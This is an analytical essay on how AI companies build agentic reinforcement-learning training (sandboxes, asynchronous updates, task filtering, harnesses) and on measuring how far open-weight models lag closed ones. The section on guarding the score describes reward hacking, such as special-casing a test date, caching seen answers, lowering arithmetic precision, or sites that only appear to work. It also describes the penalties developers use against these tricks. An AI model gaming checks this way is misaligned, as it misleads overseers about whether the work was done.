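In reasoning RL, a model writes one long answer and a program checks it, whereas in agentic training the model acts, sees the result and acts again. A coding agent might search a program for the cause of a fault, edit two files, run the tests, read the errors and try another edit, and it can continue like this for hours. Developers usually still use some version of GRPO to turn scores into model updates, so the new skill is mostly in building the software environments where the model trains, the checks that score it, and the systems that keep thousands of attempts running at once.

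### Hundreds of actions and one score

Each attempt needs its own sandbox, an isolated computer that the model can change or break without affecting anything else. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a system that runs tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, created 51,219,741 sandboxes while training and testing Kimi K3, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a close reading of the model's technical report. It started them from about 1.5 million images, or saved copies of a prepared computer. Sandboxes that shared the host computer's operating system crashed or froze when agents behaved aggressively, so Moonshot gave each agent a complete virtual machine.

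Attempts also finish at very different times. Suppose a company runs 64 attempts, each on its own chip, and that 63 attempts take ten minutes and the last takes two hours. If the next update has to wait for all 64, the chips are busy less than 10% of the time.

*GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu's report on its model of that name, describes a way around this. One group of chips generates attempts continuously while another updates the model, starting each update as soon as enough attempts have finished. But a long attempt may then start under one version of the model and end under a later one, which can make training unstable. Zhipu's software records which versions produced each attempt and discards the attempt if the oldest version is too out of date. The report doesn't state the cutoff. The choice matters because a strict cutoff would discard mostly long attempts, which are the ones agentic training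 is meant to improve.

Moonshot handled the same problem by pausing unfinished attempts once a set fraction had finished and resuming them in the next round. According to codepointer, saving a sandbox takes 133 milliseconds and resuming it takes 49. A paused sandbox uses no processor time or memory, which saves a lot because a sandbox can spend about 98% of its time waiting for the model's next action.

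The final score is hard to interpret because a pass or a fail carries at most one bit of information about an attempt that may contain hundreds of actions. If an attempt fails because of one bad edit among 200 actions, plain GRPO discourages all 200, including the 199 sensible ones. Some methods instead give credit to individual steps. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested both approaches on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. With either approach, the trained models solved more tasks than the original models, even when every model had many tries at each task. A small model can therefore learn something new from a single final score per attempt, and DeepSeek also relies on final scores for its much larger agents. Step-by-step credit should still need fewer attempts, which might make training less expensive.

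### One coding task, from repository to updated model

Suppose somebody reported that an open-source Python library rejects the date 29 February, and a maintainer fixed it. GitHub, the site where most such projects live, keeps the report, the fix and the tests that came with it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes mining millions of such pairs of reports and fixes. Combining its account with Zhipu's, the task would go through these steps:

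1. Filters check that the report is clear and that the fix comes with tests.
2. An AI agent installs the library and everything it depends on, works out how to run the tests, and saves the result as an image.
3. The software applies the maintainer's fix. DeepSeek keeps the environment only if at least one failing test now passes and no passing test now fails.
4. The software removes the fix, starts perhaps eight sandboxes from the image, and gives the model the report. In each sandbox, the model reads, edits and runs code until it thinks it has finished.
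5. The software runs the tests and compares each attempt's score with the group's average, as in reasoning RL. Suppose two of the eight attempts pass.
6. The training software makes the actions in the two successes more likely and the others less likely. It skips text that the tools produced, such as error messages, because the model did not write it. It then sends the new parameters to the chips that generate attempts.

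A sandbox may crash through no fault of the model, and scoring that as a failure would penalize the model for an error it didn't make. Zhipu therefore drops crashed attempts. If five of the eight attempts in a group remain, it repeats some of them to fill the group, and if only four remain, it discards the group.

A less visible fault comes from converting tokens to text and back. The same text can end up split into different tokens, so the training software may credit the wrong action. Zhipu's software avoids this by passing along the exact tokens. These fixes, like most in reasoning RL, are easy to copy once published.

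### Choosing the tasks and guarding the score

The library task was usable because a human had already written tests for it. Having tests does not show whether a model would benefit from practising on the task, or how much of its training should consist of similar tasks. DeepSeek used 50,275 search tasks (59% of the total), 24,667 coding tasks, 5,908 tasks that involved running code to solve problems, and 4,417 general tasks (5%), such as planning a trip. It does not explain these proportions, so a rival that copied them would not know whether DeepSeek chose them deliberately or they reflected which tasks were easiest to make.

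The tasks also have to be hard enough. For its general tasks, DeepSeek had an AI agent invent problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, along with the tools for solving them and the program that checks the answers. In one example, the model must plan three days of travel without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, under spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. In a sample of 50 such tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12% and the best closed model solved 62%.

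DeepSeek then kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 tries. This filter removes impossible tasks but lets through many that are nearly useless. A task that the model solves 1% of the time has a 63% chance of passing, yet the model would learn nothing from most groups of eight attempts at it because none would succeed. Zhipu filtered out search questions that were too easy by removing any that a model without tools answered correctly at least once in eight tries.

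Followers can easily separate hard questions from broken ones by checking whether a stronger model can solve them. For mathematics and science, Zhipu kept questions that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could. The company with the best model has no stronger one to check against, so it needs another method.

Writing a check that a model cannot cheat is probably the least codified of these skills. A model could pass the test in the library example by making 29 February a special case, without fixing the real fault. codepointer lists some of the tricks that Moonshot penalises. When K3 practises speeding up programs for graphics chips, it loses reward for storing answers to inputs it has already seen or for using less precise arithmetic. When it builds a website, it gets no reward if the site only appears to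 work. The software also scores a disposable copy of the sandbox, so that scoring cannot alter the original. Someone had to foresee each trick or catch a model using it, and a published list covers only the tricks its authors know. Zhipu has an AI agent look for shortcuts in newly generated tasks, guided by rules that people wrote, but the report does not include them.

### Fitting the model to its harness

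The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools. It runs the commands the model writes and controls how much of the earlier work the model is given at each step. DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps its reasoning from one tool call to the next but drops it when the user sends a new message. Some harnesses present tool output as user messages, so the model may lose its reasoning after every tool call. DeepSeek recommends turning reasoning off in those harnesses.

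On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, V3.2 scored 46.4 with reasoning in Anthropic's Claude Code and 39.3 without reasoning in the Terminus harness. Because both the harness and the use of reasoning changed, the seven-point difference can't be attributed to the harness alone. On a test of fixing real software bugs, V3.2 scored between 72 and 74 across several harnesses, with reasoning on or off.

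Some harness skills have already lost much of their value, so a late follower can skip them. On BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure facts online, V3.2 could read only 128,000 tokens at a time, and more than a fifth of the test cases exceeded that limit. Managing what stayed in its context raised its score from 51.4 to 67.6. Zhipu gained almost seven points on the same test by hiding all but the last five tool results from its model. Seven months after V3.2, Kimi K3 could read a million tokens, and condensing its earlier work raised its score only from 90.4 to 91.2. K3 had less room to improve, but its longer limit had also removed much of the original problem.

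Developers can also train a model in many harnesses so that it depends less on any one of them. Moonshot AI built a harness from interchangeable parts that can imitate Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and others, and varied the parts between groups of tasks. The model still depends somewhat on its harness. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's launch announcement, warns that the model's output may become very unstable if a harness fails to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it.

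### What a company learns from its users

Engineers can find out whether a task is solvable, or whether a model is cheating, by running the model on the task and reading its attempts. But they need users in order to learn what people ask agents to do, which mistakes bother them, and when they would rather the agent stopped to ask.

DeepSeek took its agent prompts from the internet or generated them, and says they did not come from real user interactions. Moonshot, by contrast, builds some internal tests from problems that recur in its users' work with agents. It still concedes a "noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, even though K3 scored 88.3 on a newer version of Terminal-Bench and theirs scored 84.6 and 88.8, respectively. A company has little reason to invent such a weakness, so the admission is fairly good evidence that benchmark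 tasks miss something users care about.

Moonshot says it trained K3 mainly on long, difficult tasks, and that the model now sometimes makes unexpected decisions when a request is ambiguous. A benchmark with one fixed goal does little to reward a model for asking what the user wants. Product experience would help a company notice this fault and decide how much initiative to reward, but outsiders can't easily judge how many users that takes. Moonshot found the fault with fewer customers than OpenAI has, though correcting it also requires suitable training environments.

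### What followers have published

Moonshot's reports show how quickly agentic training has grown. *Kimi K2* (July 2025) described a large system for generating agent tasks and a stage of reinforcement learning in both real and synthetic environments. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) added an "agent swarm," in which the model divides a task among several copies of itself that work in parallel. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes agentic training on attempts up to a million tokens long, with sandboxes that persist between rounds.

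*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), a study of how to train small agents, criticizes five Chinese models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, for being released without their synthetic training tasks or a detailed account of how to make them. This is a little unfair to DeepSeek, which published an outline of its workflow and a full example. But a team that has built such tasks before will find an outline much easier to follow.

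| Report | What it gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Number of tasks of each kind, rule for accepting a coding environment, outline for inventing tasks, fixes for unstable training | The synthetic tasks, the reasons for the mixture |
| *GLM-5* | Design of the asynchronous system, training software, names of the tools that build environments | The limit on out-of-date attempts, the rules for vetting generated tasks |
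| *Kimi K3* | Scale of the sandbox system and the software that runs it, structure of the training stages | Code for the reinforcement learning itself, which the sandbox release does not contain |

The reports also differ on how to combine skills. Training on one kind of task tends to worsen performance on others. Zhipu kept its rounds of reinforcement learning separate, then used copies of the model saved after earlier stages to restore what it had lost. DeepSeek trained a specialist model for each of six areas, trained one model on their output, and finished with reinforcement learning on everything together. Moonshot merged nine models, one for each pairing of three areas with three levels of effort, and Kuaishou merged five. The choice may hardly matter, or it may be that nobody outside the leading companies yet knows which method is best.

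A follower could lag in agentic training because it had spent less on computing power, even if its engineers knew everything the leader's did. DeepSeek blamed the weakness of open models on difficult tasks partly on too little computing power in post-training. It spent an amount equal to more than 10% of V3.2's pretraining cost on post-training, compared with about 5% for R1's reasoning stage.

### Environments as goods

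Followers can buy the discounted environments that Lambert describes, and they can also develop training tasks with outside firms. Zhipu, for example, worked with annotation companies on some of its mathematics and science questions, including some that require a model to use tools.

Much of the rest is free. Zhipu used two published tools to make more than 10,000 coding environments in nine programming languages, and thousands more for command-line work. RepoLaunch turns a software project into a working environment, and Harbor sets a standard format for tasks, with a description, a preconfigured computer and test scripts. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* gives environments a common set of commands, so developers can use the same environment with different training programs. Zhipu's training software, slime, is also open.

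Sandboxes have become a commodity even faster. Open Source For You reports that Moonshot's sandbox software, AgentENV, is free under the permissive MIT licence. It accepts the same commands as the sandboxes rented out by the company E2B, so a team could rent sandboxes at first and later run its own. The documentation for Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* covers using it with NeMo Gym, Nvidia's free toolkit for training environments. DeepSeek has described its own system, DSec, and *Sandman* (2026) presents another.

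In *Kimi K3*, his study notes on the release, Diogenes counts six engineering repositories under permissive licences besides the model. An independent GitHub project, also called *Kimi K3*, reimplements the report's methods in code that can run a 20-million-parameter model on a laptop. The project does not cover training on a large cluster, where a developer trying to catch up would meet most of the problems with stale attempts and crashing sandboxes.

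A company that buys a training environment also gets some of the seller's judgment, because the seller has already decided that the task is worth learning, made it solvable and closed the obvious loopholes. A vendor that also supplies a leading company may pass on more knowledge than it realises, much as equipment suppliers did between chip makers. Older environments sold at a discount may still be useful, because tasks that have become too easy for the leader's model may be about right for a weaker one.

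But difficulty depends on the model, so the buyer has to test each environment on its own model. It also has to decide how many coding tasks to buy for every search task, and to recognise when a rising score comes from a loophole the seller missed. Above all, it needs to know whether practice in an environment makes the product better. That requires private tests that resemble what users do, which sellers usually can't supply. A well-funded newcomer could therefore buy a large collection and still train a mediocre agent. Joint development of the kind Zhipu arranged probably transfers more judgment than buying from a catalogue, because the two sides can discuss why a task failed.

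### How long codification is taking

Claude Code, which Karpathy called the first convincing agent, appeared in February 2025. Measured from then, the main disclosures were:

| Date | What became public | Time from Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Kimi K2's outline of task generation and joint training | 5 months |
| October 2025 | Alibaba's search agent, with its framework and methods | 8 months |
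| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2's task counts and rules for building environments | 10 months |
| February 2026 | GLM-5's asynchronous training methods | 12 months |
| May 2026 | QUEST, an open recipe for research agents | 15 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3's sandbox software | 17 months |

In reasoning RL, an open recipe that others could run took about six months to appear. For agents, the time to the nearest equivalent depends on how much a release must include. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) came with the model, the framework and what the company calls complete solutions. If that is enough, the interval was eight months. *QUEST* (2026), from a university group, describes a reproducible recipe that covers generating the tasks as well as training on them, and the interval was 15 months if that is required. Both papers cover agents that search and write reports, and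 their models are small, with about 30 to 35 billion parameters compared with 744 billion for GLM-5.

None of these reports comes with everything a newcomer would need to train a coding agent: environments, checks, a tested mixture of tasks and the training code. By December 2026, Claude Code had been out for 22 months, so codification has been slower than in reasoning RL, even though much of that earlier work was already written down when agentic training began. For example, Zhipu's reasoning stage used clipping limits of 20% and 28%, the same values that Yu and colleagues had published eleven months before.

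The comparison is rough because Anthropic must have been training agents before it released one, and the starting date is unknown. DAPO also had an easier target, a fixed score on one mathematics test, while the range of work people expect from agents keeps growing.

The knowledge that remains unwritten may be hard to pass on by publishing. If a company released every environment it used, many would be too easy for the newest models within a year. Rules for generating and filtering tasks stay useful for longer, and both DeepSeek and Zhipu have published some. Those rules can measure how hard a task is, but a person still has to decide which kinds of work the model should practise.

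## Did rivals catch up faster or slower after each shift?

Most measurements of catch-up time compare open-weight models with closed ones. Since DeepSeek released V3 at the end of 2024, the best open-weight models have come mainly from Chinese companies and the best closed models from American ones, so this roughly compares followers with leaders. Nearly every measurement from 2025 and 2026 puts the followers less than a year behind, but the measurements conflict on whether the gap has shrunk or grown since reasoning models appeared.

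### Three eras with separate tests

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into an early scaling era, a reasoning era that began with o1-preview, and an agentic era. They used different benchmarks for each because developers train towards a popular benchmark until every good model does well on it and it no longer separates leaders from followers. The early tests included grade-school word problems and short programming exercises. The reasoning tests included AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of obscure expert-level questions. The agentic tests covered command-line work, web research, banking tasks and software engineering. Within each era, they scaled the scores so that the best result was 100 and averaged them into a composite.

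They then timed how long an open-weight model took to match the closed model that opened the era:

| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 17 to 20 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | Updated R1, May 2025 | 8.5 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |

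The early era's catch-up time depends on which GPT-3.5 release date is used. GPT-3.5 reached the public with ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, 19.8 months before Meta released Llama 3.1. Cloutier and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which developers got in March 2023, 16.7 months before Llama 3.1. Counting from the later date, the gap in each era closed in about half the time of the one before, a trend Cloutier and colleagues call "remarkably consistent".

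The first gap also seems to have shrunk. Meta's Llama 2, the first open-weight model to come near the frontier, scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a gap of 35.8 points. In the reasoning era, R1 started only 12.1 points behind. But the two gaps come from different tests, each scaled to a different best model, so they don't show that the gap shrank to a third of its size. GPT-4 had also been out for four months when Llama 2 appeared, so Llama 2 was more than 35.8 points behind the frontier.

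Seven weeks before o1-preview began the shift to reasoning, Llama 3.1 scored 86 on the early tests and GPT-4o scored 95.5, a gap of 9.5 points. If the scales were comparable, the rise to 12.1 points would be a small reset. The gap was presumably wider during the four months between o1-preview and R1, but Cloutier and colleagues give no figure for those months.

### Five answers for one model

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks instead set thresholds, five percentage points apart on most benchmarks, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. R1 crossed several of the thresholds that o1-preview had been the first to cross, so those gaps lasted 4.3 months. Cloutier and colleagues got 8.5 months for o1-preview because they measured how long it took an open-weight model to match its average score, which didn't happen until R1's May 2025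 update. Both figures can be right, since an open-weight model can match a closed one on some benchmarks months before it matches it overall.

Other tests gave different results. In METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), R1 did slightly better than o1-preview on mostly private tasks that required using a computer, such as finding security flaws or writing software. But on six machine learning research problems, it did no better than GPT-4o and much worse than the full o1. METR estimated that open-weight models were about seven months behind overall.

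*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) is more pessimistic. It uses WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine learning tasks that require a model to understand unfamiliar data. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open-weight model, including R1 and its May update, had caught up with o1 on these tasks.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index by estimating how hard each one is. On the October 2025 version, o1-preview scored 134.6, and DeepSeek's updated V3 from March 2025 scored 136.2. An earlier model may have passed o1-preview first, so the 6.4 months between the two releases is an upper limit on the time rivals took to catch up.

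| Yardstick | First open-weight model to match o1-preview | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on single benchmarks | R1 | 4.3 |
| METR's computer tasks | R1 | 4.3 |
| Epoch AI's index | Updated V3, or an earlier model | 6.4 at most |
| Cloutier and colleagues' composite | Updated R1 | 8.5 |
| WeirdML | None by August 2025 | More than 11 |

The catch-up time for the same closed model therefore ranges from about four months to almost a year. The fastest results are also weaker evidence about reasoning RL than they seem. R1 had a 50% chance of completing METR's computer tasks that took human experts about 35 minutes, but V3, the model it was built on, had the same chance on tasks of about 33 minutes. DeepSeek's reasoning training had added very little on these tasks, so R1's success on them came mostly from DeepSeek's skill at earlier stages of training.

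### Looking back and looking ahead

The word "gap" can mean two things, as scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leaders were at the level the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the level the leaders have now. If the follower is G points behind, then roughly

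backward-looking gap = G / the leader's recent speed

forward-looking gap = G / the follower's future speed

Suppose a follower trails the leader by 8 points, the leader has been gaining 2 points a month, and the follower will gain 1 point a month. The leader was at the follower's current score four months ago, but the follower will need eight months to reach the leader's current score. These two measures of the lag are equal only if both companies improve at the same rate.

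scaling01, a pseudonymous analyst, worked out both for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. On Epoch AI's index, K3 had a provisional score between those of two OpenAI models from February and March, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind looking back. The leading model, however, was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available to selected organisations in April. If the trends for Moonshot and Zhipu continued, they would match its estimated score at the end of December 2026, a forward-looking gap of 8.6 to 8.8 months. A trend line fitted to all the leading Chinese models gave 11 months.

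The choice of index mattered even more. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, K3's backward-looking gap was only 1.2 to 1.6 months. Agent tasks and short coding problems, the kinds of work Moonshot had trained K3 to do, make up 58% of that index. scaling01 considers it a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch's index for measuring general ability.

Cloutier and colleagues' closing times are forward-looking gaps that have already closed. The analysis of 17 benchmarks measures intervals the same way but assigns each one to the date of the open-weight model, which makes its gaps backward-looking. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 therefore count as the gap in January 2025, but would count as the gap in September 2024 in a forward-looking study. Researchers can still only forecast the forward-looking gap for the newest closed models.

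### Has the gap grown since R1?

In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap did not halve. It was smallest around the time of R1 and then grew. By 2026, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions are harder for developers to train on. The trend was similar on both types of benchmark.

Part of the dip at R1 comes from how the analysis assigns dates. o1-preview crossed many thresholds on the same day, so any follower that crossed them four months later had a four-month gap on each. The harder thresholds that R1 missed were recorded later, as longer gaps. Even so, Amodei's crossover point would predict a gap that is smallest early in a paradigm and then widens.

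The figures from private tests may also be too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes set them up badly. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to cross a threshold early by luck. OpenAI also had access to part of one private mathematics test.

Poor hosting can't explain all of the difference, though. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) (Z.ai is another name for Zhipu). On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3, against 81.0 for GPT-5.5 and 87.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7, against 78.0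 for GPT-5.5 and 60.7 for Opus 4.8. Some of the wider gap on PortBench may come from the difference in tasks rather than from the test being unpublished. But the pattern is what one would expect if Zhipu had tuned its model to public tests.

Epoch AI's general index shows a smaller and steadier gap. In October 2025, it put open-weight models an average of three months and about 7 points behind. Since January 2026, the average has been four months, which corresponds to 8 points, but the scores are too uncertain for this slight rise to mean much. In the May 2026 data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a plausible range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, released eight months before K2.6, and GPT-5.5, released three days after it.

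Small revisions can also reverse the order of two models. In the October data, R1's May 2025 update scored slightly below o3-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI released in January 2025, but in the data from the following May it scored slightly above. The revision changed an apparent failure to catch up into a catch-up time of 3.9 months, even though neither model had changed.

Cybersecurity tests give some evidence that the gap has not kept growing since R1. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, while the best ones in mid-2026 were 4 to 7 months behind. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on short tasks that each tested a particular skill, and a model almost seven months older in a simulated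 attack on a company network. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks, but also suggests that followers lag more on long tasks.

The cyber gap may have widened again since then. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind. AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jump by closed ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber skills. No open-weight model has reached a jump like that, so the backward-looking gap does not yet include it.

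| Source and measure | Follower | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Average, October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, general index | Average since January 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Almost 7 |
| scaling01, Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |
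| Epoch AI, judging furniture assembly from photos | Open-weight models, September 2026 | 7 |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 |

CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 agrees with the six months that Cloutier and colleagues found, although the two used different tests. Most of the single-model figures are between four and seven months, with no clear trend over the few months they cover.

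### Does the delay halve each time?

Cloutier and colleagues compare three eras, so there are only two changes between them. Catch-up time fell by 49% at the first change, from 16.7 months to 8.5, and by 44% at the second, from 8.5 months to 4.8. The second fall is only 29% if the agentic era starts with GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5. They start the era with Opus 4.5 because most experts do, citing its reliability, although GPT-5.2 did better on their agentic tests.

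Choosing a different starting model changes the pattern completely. DeepSeek's V3 came out 7.4 months after GPT-4o and roughly matched it, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. So by the end of the early era, followers were already catching up faster than they later did with o1-preview, which took 8.5 months. The sequence of 7.4, 8.5 and then 4.8 to 6 months looks more like a small reset followed by a decline than a steady halving. But GPT-4o was easy to match, because OpenAI had built it mainly to be faster and cheaper than GPT-4, and the frontier had hardly moved for a year.

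One could also date the agentic era from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model released that November, could complete tasks only about as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet could. That would make the agentic delay 8.4 months, almost exactly the same as the reasoning delay.

Followers may also have become better at scoring well on benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can raise its score on a public benchmark by building many training environments that closely resemble it. They chose newer agentic benchmarks to limit memorisation, but developers can still train on similar tasks. Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on their composite 37 days after Fable 5 came out, yet Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their own work.

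Developers seem to work hardest where a public ranking shows them to be behind. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Developers improved most in the categories where they trailed their competitors, and the top of the ranking became more crowded. But they kept their particular strengths, so the models had not become interchangeable. Some of this improvement is real, but a composite of popular tests will show more catching up than a test that nobody is optimizing for.

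Delays before release distort the trend too. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Anthropic probably finished Mythos no earlier than mid-February 2026, about 114 days before it released Fable 5, a related model for general use. Cloutier and colleagues mention these figures to show that long safety testing is nothing new and so can't explain why the agentic gap closed faster. But even a constant delay makes the fall in the gaps look steeper than it was. If the leader had each model four months before release and the follower released its own immediately, the true gaps would be 20.7, 12.5 and 8.8 months, a fall of 40% and then 30%.

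The leading American companies have also been releasing models more often, on average every 213 days in the early era, 120 in the reasoning era and 51 in the agentic era. Each release is therefore probably a smaller step and easier to match. Moonshot, by contrast, usually leaves about six months between major releases, so it may have the necessary skill for months before demonstrating it in a new model. The difference between 4.8 and 6 months could easily be due to release schedules.

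The delay can't keep halving for long. Another halving would bring it to between 2.4 and 3 months, and the one after that to 1.5 months at most. Epoch AI points out that a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. To catch up faster than that, followers would have to work out the method before the leader released anything.

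The delay probably did fall from the early era to the reasoning era, since almost every yardstick for o1-preview gives less than 17 months. A further fall in the agentic era is much less certain.

### Rivals with plenty of chips

Anthropic and Meta are better tests of the tacit barrier than DeepSeek because they have plenty of money and chips. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, the first Anthropic model to outscore o1-preview was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5.4 months later. DeepSeek took about as long on most measures, although Anthropic had much more computing power. A shortage of chips therefore seems to explain little of the delay. Learning the method probably explains more, but Anthropic may also have given the method lower priority because it was focusing on coding.

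Meta had more trouble catching up. Its Llama 4 Maverick came out 6.8 months after o1-preview and scored 133.5, just below o1-preview and nearly three points below DeepSeek's updated V3, which had come out twelve days earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used about a third less computing power to train Maverick than DeepSeek used for V3. Meta could have afforded far more, so money can't have been the main obstacle. Maverick was not a reasoning model, and its weakness may have been partly in pretraining.

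A year later, Meta had nearly caught up. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April, slightly below Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months before. During that year, Meta had hired heavily for its new superintelligence group. This is roughly what one would expect if Meta had lacked skill that moves with people, as it did among Collins's laser builders. But Meta also changed its management and spent heavily on chips, so its progress can't be attributed to hiring alone.

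OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released 17 days after Anthropic's Opus 4.5, beat it on Cloutier and colleagues' agentic tests. Users still found Anthropic's product better because OpenAI's harness, the software around the model, was comparatively crude. Judged by benchmarks, the leading companies were almost level in agentic training from the start. Anthropic stood out for its skill in making a good product, which these tests hardly measure.

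### Computing power and copying

Zhipu and MiniMax together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing power in 2025. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the overall gap in computing power between leaders and followers has not changed much, and that this is why the gap in ability has not changed much either. If so, a steady gap of several months is weak evidence about skill, because it would persist even if followers knew everything the leaders know.

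The same companies spend much more on experiments than on the final training of their models. A follower could skip most of those experiments if it could learn everything it needed from published recipes and researchers' gossip. The spending is therefore indirect evidence that followers still have a lot to find out for themselves, though some of the money surely goes toward new ideas of their own.

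Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, helps followers catch up. Developers have transferred much of R1's reasoning to smaller models with only about 4 billion tokens of its output, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that such copying lets a company reach a given level of capability with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. A follower still needs to do its own reinforcement learning.

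The US government thinks copying matters far more. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies called this "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

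Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found many examples of distillation. In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 of o1's answers to train an Alibaba model, and published the results in November 2024, two months after o1-preview was released. But most of the examples AsiaOne describes are academic projects or smaller models for particular jobs. The examples show that the practice is common and started early, but not how much it contributed to the best models.

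China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the analyst Brendan Burke, who credits Chinese companies with making the attention mechanism about ten times cheaper to run because they were short of chips. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says the simplest explanation for Zhipu's results is that the company is very good at what it does and has worked on the same line of models since 2021. These explanations are compatible with distillation, since a company that is good at training models can also learn from a competitor's outputs, and using those outputs well probably takes some skill.

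The tacit barrier could be larger than the measured gap, because followers can copy the leader's outputs. A follower four months behind could have needed a year to reach the same level without them. The gap has shrunk since the early era, which could mean that tacit skills now spread faster or that followers have found better ways to do without them.

### The forecasts of late 2026

In late 2026 the followers' two sources of outside help, distillation and overseas computing power, came under pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic had strengthened their safeguards against distillation, and from November 19 a US rule required licences for supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power from overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major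 releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is even more pessimistic. Nine months would be about double the average lag on Epoch AI's general index in early 2026, but within the range that the 17-benchmark analysis had already found on private tests. Checking the forecast will therefore require measuring the lag the same way before and after.

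If the gap does widen, the cause will not be a new training paradigm. A wider gap could still be evidence about followers' skill, because those that had relied on distillation would have to manage without it. Zhipu may be an early example. It had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, before the chip rule could have had much effect, but delayed it. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, which suggests that some of Zhipu's earlier speed came from distillation. But GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Zhipu released that month instead, so some of the delay may come from learning to train at a new scale, which Zhipu would have had to do even if it could still distill.

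## Can AI models supply the missing skill?

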